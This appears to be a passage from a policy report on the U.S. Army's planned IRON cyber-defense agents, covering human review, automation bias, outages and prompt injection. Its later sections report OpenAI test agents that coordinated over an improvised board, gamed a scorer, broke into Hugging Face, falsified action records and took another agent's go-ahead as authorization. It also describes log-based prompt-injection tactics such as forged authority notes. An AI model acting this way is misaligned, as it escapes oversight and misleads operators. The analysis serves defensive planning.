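Congress writes much of its military AI policy into the annual defense authorization act. The act for fiscal year 2026 has a subtitle on AI within its title on cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, considers two of the act's requirements among the most notable. The Pentagon must set up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials and develop a standard framework for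 assessing the AI models it uses.

The committee has little to do with IRON. Its task, according to bill text quoted by DefenseScoop, is to write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach human abilities in all areas. The assessment framework could be more relevant, because it might apply to the commercial model inside IRON. An assessment would help the Army choose a model with reliable confidence scores, for example, but it would not determine whether that model may disconnect a server without human approval.

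The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on June 10, 2026. According to Liang, the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and set out what that involves. People would have to be able to supervise autonomous systems, intervene, and return them to manual control. The systems would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon, which would have to consider many of the same issues when it updated its directive.

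The Senate's wording concerns responsibility "over the use of force," so it probably would not apply to IRON. If it did, IRON might already satisfy much of it, because it has a kill switch, records every action and lets administrators change the settings. The draft bars AI from making one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang describes no comparable ban for cyber defense and says the draft otherwise largely supports the Pentagon's efforts to use more agents.

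The near-miss repository would be the most valuable idea for Griffin to copy. If an administrator cancels a mistaken isolation three seconds before it takes effect, there is no outage, so no user will complain and the service tickets may not show the mistake. Unless someone records the incident, the officers who set the thresholds won't know that an outage nearly happened.

The House Armed Services Committee released the final *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on December 8 (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The bill includes a pilot program for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems, which is nearly the reverse of Griffin's task.

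If the bill's final provisions on cyberspace or AI include a rule for defensive agents, that rule would override the Pentagon policies described here once the bill became law.

### What commanders have to decide

A lawyer would have few grounds for objecting to IRON's isolation of the sergeant's laptop. The Army owns the computer, an authorizing official would have accepted the risk of running IRON, and an administrator could reverse the action. Much the same would be true of isolating the evacuation server, where a mistake might be fatal. The public rules barely distinguish between the two cases, so Army commanders have to make that distinction themselves.

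They would determine which computers IRON may isolate without human approval, how confident it must be, how long it must wait and whether any of this changes in wartime. The risk continuum that Eubank's staff began considering in April is meant to settle these questions. No public rule sets a maximum rate of wrong isolations, limits how many computers an agent may disconnect before a person must review the situation, or establishes what happens when IRON's authorizing official and a server's owner disagree.

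The authorization to operate may be the best place for the Army to write down its answers. If it required a person to approve the isolation of any mission server, Task Force Secure could not remove that safeguard just by changing a threshold. It would need the authorizing official to sign off on the extra risk. The Army has not publicly named that official or released any conditions for IRON.

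## Can a person catch an agent's mistakes in time?

An Army rule requiring a person to approve the isolation of every mission server would help only if that person could recognize a bad request and answer before the intruder did serious damage. A small team can probably do this for a few requests an hour, but it could not do it for hundreds. Experiments also suggest that reviewers let many of a machine's mistakes through even when they have time to look.

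### How fast attackers and analysts work

Security companies often measure an attacker's speed by breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to move from first access to a network to another machine on it. CrowdStrike (2026), one of the companies in the Army's April exercise, reported that criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025 and 27 seconds in the fastest case. It also reported that intruders were 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. An intruder can also do harm before breaking out. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions a case in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

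CrowdStrike sells automated defenses, and these figures are about criminals. A foreign military might move slowly in peacetime to stay hidden, but as fast as possible in a war. Breakout time is also measured from the break-in, not the first alert. If a sensor takes ten minutes to detect an intruder with the average breakout time, the defenders have 19 minutes left.

Analysts can decide simple cases well within that time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) found that professional analysts took about two minutes per suspicious email, with or without an AI agent's help. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but its totals add up only if they are minutes.) Deciding whether to disconnect a server is harder, and five minutes would be quick if the analyst had to phone someone.

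AI is much faster. The language models that Canale tested took between 0.9 and 6 seconds per alert. AIDA, the design by Tsegai and colleagues in which agents challenge each other's verdicts, took 12.7 seconds per alert, so one copy could judge about 280 an hour.

A person therefore has time to make one careful decision against the average intruder, but not against the fastest. Against the average intruder, the main problem is the number of other requests waiting.

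### Two hundred requests an hour

Suppose four analysts spend five minutes on each approval, so that together they clear 48 requests an hour. If agents send 200 an hour, the backlog grows by 152 an hour. A request that arrives about nine minutes after the surge begins will wait 29 minutes before anyone opens it, which is as long as the average breakout time. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour will wait more than three hours.

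The analysts could approve requests without looking at them, delay the defense, or let the agents act alone. If they looked at every request, they would have 72 seconds for each. The Army would need 17 analysts on duty at once to give each request the full five minutes.

Requests could still pile up even if they averaged fewer than 48 an hour, because attacks come in bursts. If 30 requests arrived together on an otherwise quiet night, the four analysts would need 40 minutes to finish them.

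Grouping requests would help more. If 150 of the 200 requests concerned the same malicious program, an officer could examine the evidence once and approve all 150 isolations. The remaining 50 would be only slightly more than the team could handle. But one bad approval would disconnect 150 computers, so the officer should spend longer on that decision than on isolating a single laptop.

Canale's simulation shows the same limit on a larger scale. It scores each detection system by the share of attacks it finds while raising no more than ten false alarms a day, on the reasoning that analysts' attention is scarcer than computing power. When the simulated network grew tenfold and the cap on false alarms stayed the same, that share fell by half. The Army's network is very large, so a method that works for one headquarters may overwhelm the analysts when the Army extends it to the rest.

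### How many mistakes are there to catch?

The most relevant test, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), put four AI models through 40 simulated intrusions each. The models could isolate computers, block internet domains and reset user accounts while the attacker kept advancing. GPT-5.2 acted in every intrusion and took at least one wrong action in 82.5 percent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained, acting in 62.5 percent of intrusions and taking a wrong action in 45 percent.

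Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also acted against harmless targets, taking roughly four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. At that rate, about 60 of the 200 requests in the example would be wrong.

Barnes's figures are only a rough guide to IRON. The models are about a year old, the evidence included text planted to mislead them, and no human analysts took the same test for comparison. But in about half of their actions, the models had not first looked up trustworthy evidence about the target, and a simple software check could reject such requests before they reached an analyst. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for defensive agents, in which a fixed boundary limits what each agent may request and checks its report before the system acts on it.

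Agents have also struggled with long investigations. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with researchers from Canada's defense department, tested how well 11 models analyzed 25 security incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, correctly answering an average of 82 percent of the questions about each incident, but it got every question right for only eight incidents. Early mistakes often led to later ones. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious file from the network traffic could not analyze it.

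Repairs to a computer after a break-in have to be complete. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on copies of the disks from ten compromised cloud computers. The models had to work out what the intruder had done and write a repair plan. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4 percent, and no model found and fixed everything on any of the ten computers. The models tended to apply the obvious first fix and leave others undone. They were also worse at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder back in than at finding other traces of the break-in.

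Missing steps are especially hard for a human reviewer to catch. A reviewer who sees four sensible repairs may approve them all without noticing that a fifth is missing. The computer then goes back into service with the intruder's way in still open.

Newer models do much better in some tests. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9 percent of the points in a public competition on investigating attacks, and two versions of GPT-5.6 earned over 91 percent. However, the competition consists of specific questions, and the agents received context from earlier questions for most of them. The dataset is also old and public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the data, probably because the answers were in their training data.

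Agents did far worse when they had to find the attacks themselves. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports on a test of this by Simbian, a company that sells security agents. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 46 percent, which was below the company's pass mark of 50. Every model missed whole categories of attack.

These scores will soon be out of date, but language models still made serious mistakes in Canale's simulation from November 2026. They removed 90 percent of the false alarms they were given, but also 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Canale's recommended system, which uses Gemini 4, caught 61 percent of attacks with about six false alarms a day. It caught only 17 percent of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it. Analysts would therefore be most useful against new types of attack, which are also the ones they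 have the least experience with.

### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

People often accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Psychologists call this automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better agents may therefore make fewer mistakes, but people may check their work less closely.

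Bono's experiment at Microsoft is the closest evidence for a system like IRON. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to judge 25 reported emails each, some with an AI agent's verdicts and explanations and some without any sign of AI. For each analyst, Bono planted one dangerous email that the agent labeled safe and one safe email that it labeled dangerous.

The agent's wrong verdicts made trained analysts worse at spotting attacks. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46 percent of the dangerous emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, while analysts working without AI missed 17 percent of the same kind of email.

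They treated the agent's warnings differently. Analysts with the agent wrongly accepted 54 percent of its false alarms, while the control group made the same mistake on 48 percent of those emails. The difference could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's warnings, and they spent longer on dangerous emails than the control group. But using their own judgment did not make them good at catching false alarms. If reviewers made mistakes at the same rate on the 60 wrong requests in the example, they would approve about 32 of them, even with no backlog.

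Analysts might do better on Army servers. The experiment gave four points for catching a dangerous email and one for correctly passing a safe one, so participants had reason to call an email dangerous when in doubt. An analyst who expected blame for an outage would probably be stricter about approving isolations, but could also refuse more of the correct ones.

Military training may help too. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for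 the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

That is encouraging, but the cadets could check the answer against a picture guide, and an analyst checking a server often has no equivalent. The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure includes everyone who kept their first answer for any reason, so it is weak evidence that people distrust AI. Distrust can still be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example. In 1988 its crew shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the ship's computer identification of it as civilian.

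Time pressure may not make people defer to an AI more often, but it can make their mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgment in only 29. Being rushed didn't make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made their errors larger.

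The layout of an approval screen could matter as much as the time an analyst has to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. If an analyst could approve an isolation with one click but had to write a paragraph to refuse it, the Army would be encouraging approval. Requiring the same short explanation for either answer would be better.

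Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. In a literature review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who had little reason to care about the task. The four that found no bias all used experts working in their own field. However, Bono's participants were also experts, and their pay depended on accuracy.

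### A long shift with an AI assistant

Short experiments can't reproduce the effects of doing this work every day. Analysts talk of alert fatigue, the loss of attention from handling too many alerts, most of them harmless. According to Tsegai and colleagues, a large security center may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a tiny share come from real break-ins. *REFINE* (2026) cites research that found mental overload directly worsens analysts' decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) uses the 2013 breach of the retailer Target to illustrate how a company can overlook its security vendor's warnings among all the others.

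Approval requests would add to this flow. If nearly every request were correct, analysts would learn that they could safely click "approve." If many were wrong, analysts might start refusing by habit. Either way, a person would still decide on each request, but with less thought.

AI can also relieve the burden. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months studying a university's security center, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an AI assistant that gathers evidence and drafts a report on each alert. The assistant can look up information but cannot change anything on the network. A person closes every case and is responsible for the result.

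Experienced analysts could choose to use the assistant during the last four months. They reused its work in their final reports in more than 90 percent of cases, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time. The assistant seemed to win them over because it laid out its evidence as an analyst would, which made it easy to check.

The reuse rate could mean that the drafts were good or that analysts had stopped checking them, so it doesn't show how well people catch mistakes. In the queue example, if the same help cut a five-minute approval by 30 to 50 percent, the four analysts could clear 69 to 96 requests an hour. That would be a big improvement, but more than half of the 200 requests would still be waiting after an hour.

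Faster review also makes analysts depend on what the AI shows them. Banstola and colleagues cite an earlier study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or got facts wrong. A reviewer who reads only such a summary can't notice what it omits. An approval screen should therefore link each claim to the original record, even if analysts check only the important claims.

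### What people know that sensors don't

Supporters of human review argue that people know things about the mission that are not in the security data. A colleague may know about the supply sergeant's trip to Poland, and an operations officer may know that a server must stay up tonight because a unit is moving. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that their own system, AIDA, has this gap, and that some alerts remain ambiguous without information such as a computer's purpose or approved maintenance. They recommend human review of high-impact decisions even though AIDA did very well in their tests.

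The Army could give IRON some of this information. Maintenance calendars and lists of important servers are ordinary records, and giving IRON access to them may help more than hiring another reviewer. A plan that a commander settled an hour ago may not be in any database IRON can read, but the analyst on duty may not know about it either. For a mission server, the best reviewer may be an officer in the unit that depends on it, so the Army would need to decide in advance whom to call at 2:10 a.m.

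A second AI could do part of the checking at machine speed, but only if the Army kept it separate from the first. When Tsegai and colleagues had agents review their own decisions, one design corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into errors. In AIDA, a separate judge overturned 31 decisions and was right every time. A separate judge still depends on the available evidence. In another test, AIDA missed an attack because a search had retrieved too little evidence, and all its agents agreed on the wrong answer.

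A more practical argument is that people need not review every request. Suppose ten of the 200 requests concern mission servers, and people review only those. Four analysts could decide all ten within 15 minutes, even if the requests arrived together. That is probably quick enough against an average intruder, provided the sensors raised the alert early.

Even then, the quality of the review matters. The earlier rule for choosing a confidence threshold, *C* / (*C* + *L*), assumed that people always decide correctly once the system asks them. If they catch only a fraction *r* of the wrong actions, waiting prevents only *r* × *C* of harm, and the threshold becomes:

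*rC* / (*rC* + *L*)

For the mission server, *C* was 200 and *L* was 50, which gave a threshold of 80 percent. Bono's analysts caught 46 percent of the false alarms. With *r* at 0.46, the threshold falls to about 65 percent, so IRON should act alone in more cases because asking a person achieves less. If better evidence and training raised *r* to 0.9, the threshold would rise to 78 percent. The Army therefore can't tell how much approval is worth until it knows how often its reviewers are right.

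Human review also leaves a named person responsible. This can improve the decision, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. But an analyst with 72 seconds per request may not be able to review each one properly. If that analyst approves a disastrous isolation, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever assigned four people to review 200 requests an hour. Eubank said that all of his command's agents worked with a human in the loop, but this would be more informative if the command also published how many requests each person handles.

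### Approving, vetoing and checking afterwards

Approval before an action makes the most sense when the action is rare, a mistake would be very costly, and the reviewer can get information that the agent lacks. Isolating the server that relays medical evacuation requests meets all three conditions, while isolating an ordinary laptop usually meets none. The evidence does not support requiring approval for every action, because the backlog would soon take longer to clear than the attack lasts, and reviewers may approve about half of the wrong requests anyway.

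The reviewer should probably judge the evidence before seeing the agent's conclusion. The cadets in the West Point experiment did this, and Bono's control group in effect did too, missing far fewer of the dangerous emails that the agent had cleared. Judging the evidence first takes longer and might make people cling to a wrong first answer, so it would suit a few servers better than hundreds of laptops.

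If actions take effect after a delay unless an analyst vetoes them, no backlog forms, because actions that nobody has reviewed go ahead anyway. Suppose there were 200 isolations an hour, each delayed by five minutes, and a review took five minutes. The four analysts could review 48 of them, and the other 152 would take effect without review. If the delay were one minute, an analyst could finish a review only by pausing the countdown, and the action would then be waiting for human approval.

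A veto also makes it easy for an analyst to let a mistake through by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, so a doubtful analyst may be tempted to let the countdown run out. Their own experiment could not measure this kind of error, and none of the other experiments described here tested a timed veto, so the Army has little evidence that one would work when the workload is heavy. A veto seems best suited to moderately serious actions that arrive slowly enough for someone to look at each one.

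Checking the agent's decisions afterwards cannot prevent a wrong isolation, but it can shorten one. It is also the only one of these arrangements that can catch an attack the agent dismissed, since a dismissal leaves nothing to approve or veto. Analysts can do these checks without the time pressure of an attack. If the ten server approvals took 50 of the team's 240 working minutes in an hour, the remaining 190 would be enough for 38 checks. Analysts could start with the computers IRON had just disconnected, so that anyone wrongly cut off would get their computer back sooner.

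Bono's results suggest hiding IRON's verdict from the people who check the alerts it dismissed. Bono instead concludes that companies should let an agent close emails it classifies as safe, because analysts who see its verdict will usually agree with it. That is a reasonable way to save time on routine email, but analysts' agreement is a poor reason to stop checking on a military network, where reviewing a small sample without the verdict could reveal a kind of attack that the agent keeps missing.

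The Army could measure this during its trials. After the April exercise, it planned to give some of the suggested AI tools to two cyber defense units for testing, Breaking Defense reported. Trainers could add known mistakes to those units' queues and record how many the analysts catch, how long they take, and whether they do worse at the end of a shift.

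## What can go wrong when AI agents defend a network?

Planting known mistakes would show how well Army reviewers catch an agent that misjudges an alert. The Army also has to prepare for a single error that disables thousands of computers, attackers who mislead the agents, and agents that go beyond their task.

### When the defense causes the outage

On April 21, 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to wrongly identify an essential part of Windows XP as a virus and quarantine it. Computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The Associated Press reported that the update disabled 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school, and that some Rhode Island hospitals stopped treating emergency patients who had no traumatic injuries. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand because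 those without a network connection couldn't download the fix.

This was an ordinary false positive, but it occurred on every computer that had the same Windows file and the same update. IRON's mistakes may also come in clusters, rather than one at a time as in the earlier examples, because computers on a large network run much the same software. An agent that misjudges a new program on one computer will probably misjudge it on all of them. A stricter confidence threshold might not help. The Windows file matched the update's description of a virus, so the software had no basis for assigning low confidence.

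A much larger outage, in July 2024, was caused by a faulty data file rather than a judgment about an attack. CrowdStrike sent the file to its security software on Windows computers, and the software crashed Windows when it tried to use the file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its own review, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and someone had to delete the file from each one. Six days after the outage began, CrowdStrike's chief executive said 97 percent of its Windows sensors were running again. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights over five days.

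Griffin's kill switch and undo function would have done little against a failure like this. If the computers failed at a steady rate during those 78 minutes, more than half a million failed in the first five.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers. If the first stage had reached only 1 percent of the computers that failed, about 85,000 would have crashed before CrowdStrike sent the file to the rest. The Army could require IRON to stage patches and any other action that affects many computers at once. The public accounts of the solicitation don't mention staged release.

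Microsoft Defender, one of the tools through which IRON will act, has had a smaller failure of this kind. On January 13, 2023, an update caused one of Defender's protective rules to delete the shortcuts people use to open programs. Withdrawing the change did not restore the shortcuts, so Microsoft had to publish a script that recreated them for common programs. If this happened on the Army's network, IRON's undo function would have no IRON command to reverse, because Defender would have deleted the shortcuts on its own.

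IRON will therefore give the Army another source of outages. The requirement to tell real threats from false positives covers only how accurately IRON identifies threats. The Army also needs a way to run the network without IRON for several days, which means enough analysts must regularly practice doing IRON's work by hand.

### When attackers mislead the agents

Wayne Sok, the Army product manager, warned companies in August that agents could "inadvertently increase our attack surface," meaning they could give intruders more ways in. According to DefenseScoop, he said that if the agents are vulnerable and adversaries attack them, "now we're exposed."

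The best-known weakness is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads as part of its work. A model receives its instructions and the material it is examining as one stream of text, and it can't always distinguish between them. An agent that defends a network reads a lot of text written by attackers. The security log, for example, records whatever username someone types when trying to log in and the address of any web page they request. A thief using the supply sergeant's laptop could name a file to look like an administrator's note approving the activity.

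This attack takes almost no effort, because the defender's own sensors deliver the message. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often it works. They created artificial security logs, added hostile text to the attack records, and asked a language model to classify each record, summarize it or recommend a response. They tried four kinds of hostile text against four levels of defense. On average, the text succeeded 26.6 percent of the time with no defense and 11.8 percent of the time with the strongest.

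The results behind these averages varied widely by tactic. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack classified as harmless, probably because developers train models to resist them. False claims of authority worked much better, leading the model to label 68 percent of the attacks harmless when there was no defense. Labeling the log text as untrusted cut this to 15 percent. The defense that was strongest overall also limited the model to a few fixed answers, but the model could still wrongly choose "harmless" and did so for 33 percent of the attacks.

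Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defense, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a forged verdict corrupted 96 percent of them. The model usually left the attack out or played it down, and seldom called it harmless outright. A reviewer who reads only the summary would have trouble noticing the problem.

Pandey and Bhujang tested only GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, without tools. Newer models resist these attacks better, but none with published results is immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly harder to mislead. Real attackers would probably succeed less often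 per attempt, because the contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of prompt-injection attacks typed directly into a chat, but on 3.77 percent of those hidden in content that an agent processed, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). IRON would mostly face hidden attacks.

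Safeguards around a model can make an agent much harder to hijack. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked a web-browsing agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection.

Even 0.5 percent may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 63 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that fails against a model once will often fail again. VentureBeat reports that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance of at least one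 success reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been almost certain. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 percent. In a tightly constrained programming environment, however, all 200 attempts against the same model failed. The Army should therefore test IRON with its actual tools and data, using repeated attacks.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for this purpose. A foreign military would have more time and money to develop them.

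Attackers could use hostile text to make IRON treat a real attack as harmless, as in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, or treat a healthy computer as if it were under attack. For example, they could shut down the server that relays medical evacuation requests, without breaking into it, by getting IRON to isolate it.

### What zero trust limits

Griffin's main protection against a misled agent is zero trust, which means checking every request, including those from inside the network. The system verifies who is making the request and whether they have permission to take that action on that computer. For IRON, this would involve checking each command an agent sends to Defender.

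Suppose an agent has permission only to isolate ordinary laptops. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent could cut off laptops but could not isolate the evacuation server, read the sergeant's email or create new accounts. The limit holds however persuasive the hostile text is, because the permission check happens outside the AI model. A confidence threshold does not provide the same protection, because text that misleads the model may also raise its confidence.

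Zero trust does not stop an agent from misusing a permission it has. If hostile text leads IRON to isolate the sergeant's laptop for no good reason, the command still comes from the right agent with the right credentials, so it passes every check. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a program that a user could trick into misusing its authority. Narrow permissions limit the damage from such a mistake but do not prevent it.

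It is even harder to catch an agent's mistake this way when someone has tricked it into doing nothing. If IRON accepts a forged note and dismisses a real attack, it sends no command, so there is nothing to check. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring the model to cite the specific parts of a record that show the activity is harmless, and letting it recommend inaction only when software can verify that evidence. This rule would suit IRON well, because a note in a filename claiming that an administrator approved the activity could not justify inaction unless the Army's own maintenance records confirmed it.

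The Army could also split the work between an agent that reads the raw logs but has no tools and a separate program that sends commands based on a short, fixed set of fields the agent fills in. The attacker's words would never reach the part of the system that can change the network, although a misled agent could still fill in the fields wrongly. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) describes a related design in which the model must report any suspected injection in a separate field alongside its decision. This is sensible because an attempt to mislead the defender is good evidence of an attack. But the researchers tested the design on only 20 poisoned alerts. By the earlier rule of thumb, even with a perfect score on those alerts, the true failure rate could be up to about 15 percent.

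Travel orders and maintenance calendars would help IRON recognize the sergeant's trip to Poland, but every source that an attacker can write to is another route for hostile text. IRON should give more weight to records that only authorized staff can change than to log entries that anyone on the internet can create.

Attackers may also try to hide what they have done. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack generally counted as successful only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of it. If IRON writes its own service tickets, a misled agent could isolate a server and then give a plausible but false reason in the ticket. The security tools should therefore record each command in a separate log that IRON cannot alter.

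### When agents go beyond their task

Sok also mentioned that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had attacked the agents or told them to do anything outside the test. Sok called the break-in a "reality check" and pointed out that the harm was unintended. "Now think of the intended effects," he said, meaning those that adversaries want to cause.

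Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

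OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well they could exploit software flaws. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Starting on July 8, roughly 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that agents had improvised in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

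The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They expected it to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

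OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports this explanation. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot."

Both accounts have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators covered and could remove confidential information from their report, although the investigators say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

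#### How IRON differs

The test was a poor model of IRON's work. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software, had switched off many of the safeguards that its customers' systems have, and let the agents run for a very long time, whereas IRON's agents will defend a network through a few known tools. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI measured this on its own models, and the Army has not said publicly which model IRON will use or how the companies will set it up.

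Another difference is that IRON will start on the Army's live network with permission to disconnect computers. This makes it more dangerous because it could do serious damage without breaking into anything, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out of an isolated environment before they could touch anything important.

IRON could also be given tasks it can't complete. Suppose the Army tells it to stop an intruder who is using an account that none of its tools can lock. A persistent agent might try one permitted action after another until it had disconnected half the headquarters, or it might look for a way around its limits. OpenAI now trains its agents to ask for help or stop safely when they can't complete a task. The Army could similarly require IRON to hand such cases to an analyst, and could test whether it does so with attacks that IRON can't stop.

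Agents may also accept approval from one another, which matters for Griffin because Sok has said that the project will combine several products. In one case, an OpenAI agent noted that an attack on Hugging Face was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first accepted it as authorization and continued. Other agents refused to join in. If one of IRON's agents could approve another's request to isolate a server, the Army might have only the appearance of a second check. Approval should come through a channel that agents cannot write to.

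#### Would anyone notice?

To deal with this kind of failure, Griffin mainly requires a kill switch and an audit trail, both of which depend on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI took too long to notice. In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and getting unauthorized internet access, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not recognize what it meant. The main attack on Hugging Face took place between July 10 and 12. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

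OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the agents unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Army could adopt the same rule for IRON, so that an uncertain officer would stop the agents by default. But 30 minutes is far too long for an agent that can isolate a computer every second, and OpenAI itself eventually wants to automate shutdowns.

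An audit trail also has to be accurate. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read them. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7 percent of the records they examined. This is another reason to keep IRON's tickets and command records where its agents cannot change them.

Eubank said in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed, and he credited the command's "tight framework," DefenseScoop reported. No public evidence contradicts him, and agents with narrow jobs and regular human checks have fewer chances to stray than those in OpenAI's test. But OpenAI could have made a similar statement in good faith in early July. Eubank's claim would be more convincing if the command explained how it looks for straying and whether it has tested that method by having an agent misbehave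 on purpose. His statement also covers only the command's existing agents, not IRON.

### What happens if the Army holds the agents back

Limiting IRON to recommendations would reduce all of these risks, but the Army would then depend on people to respond to attacks that may come faster than they can read the alerts. In the April exercise, Pugh said, the adversary launched "thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at us simultaneously," according to AFCEA.

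That scenario was imaginary, but by August 2026 officials were warning that even low-level attackers were using AI to probe networks, DefenseScoop reported. OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon be about as capable as those that had broken into Hugging Face. It warned that people might then deliberately use such models for attacks that are faster, larger and better coordinated than humans can manage.

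These warnings support the Army's case for a faster defense, but are weaker evidence that it needs agents that act alone. Many intruders, whether or not they use AI, still get in through known flaws and stolen passwords. The Army may therefore prevent more break-ins by installing patches promptly and removing unused accounts than by using automatic isolation, with less risk of an outage. Some intruders will still get through, and a foreign military would probably use better methods than an ordinary criminal.

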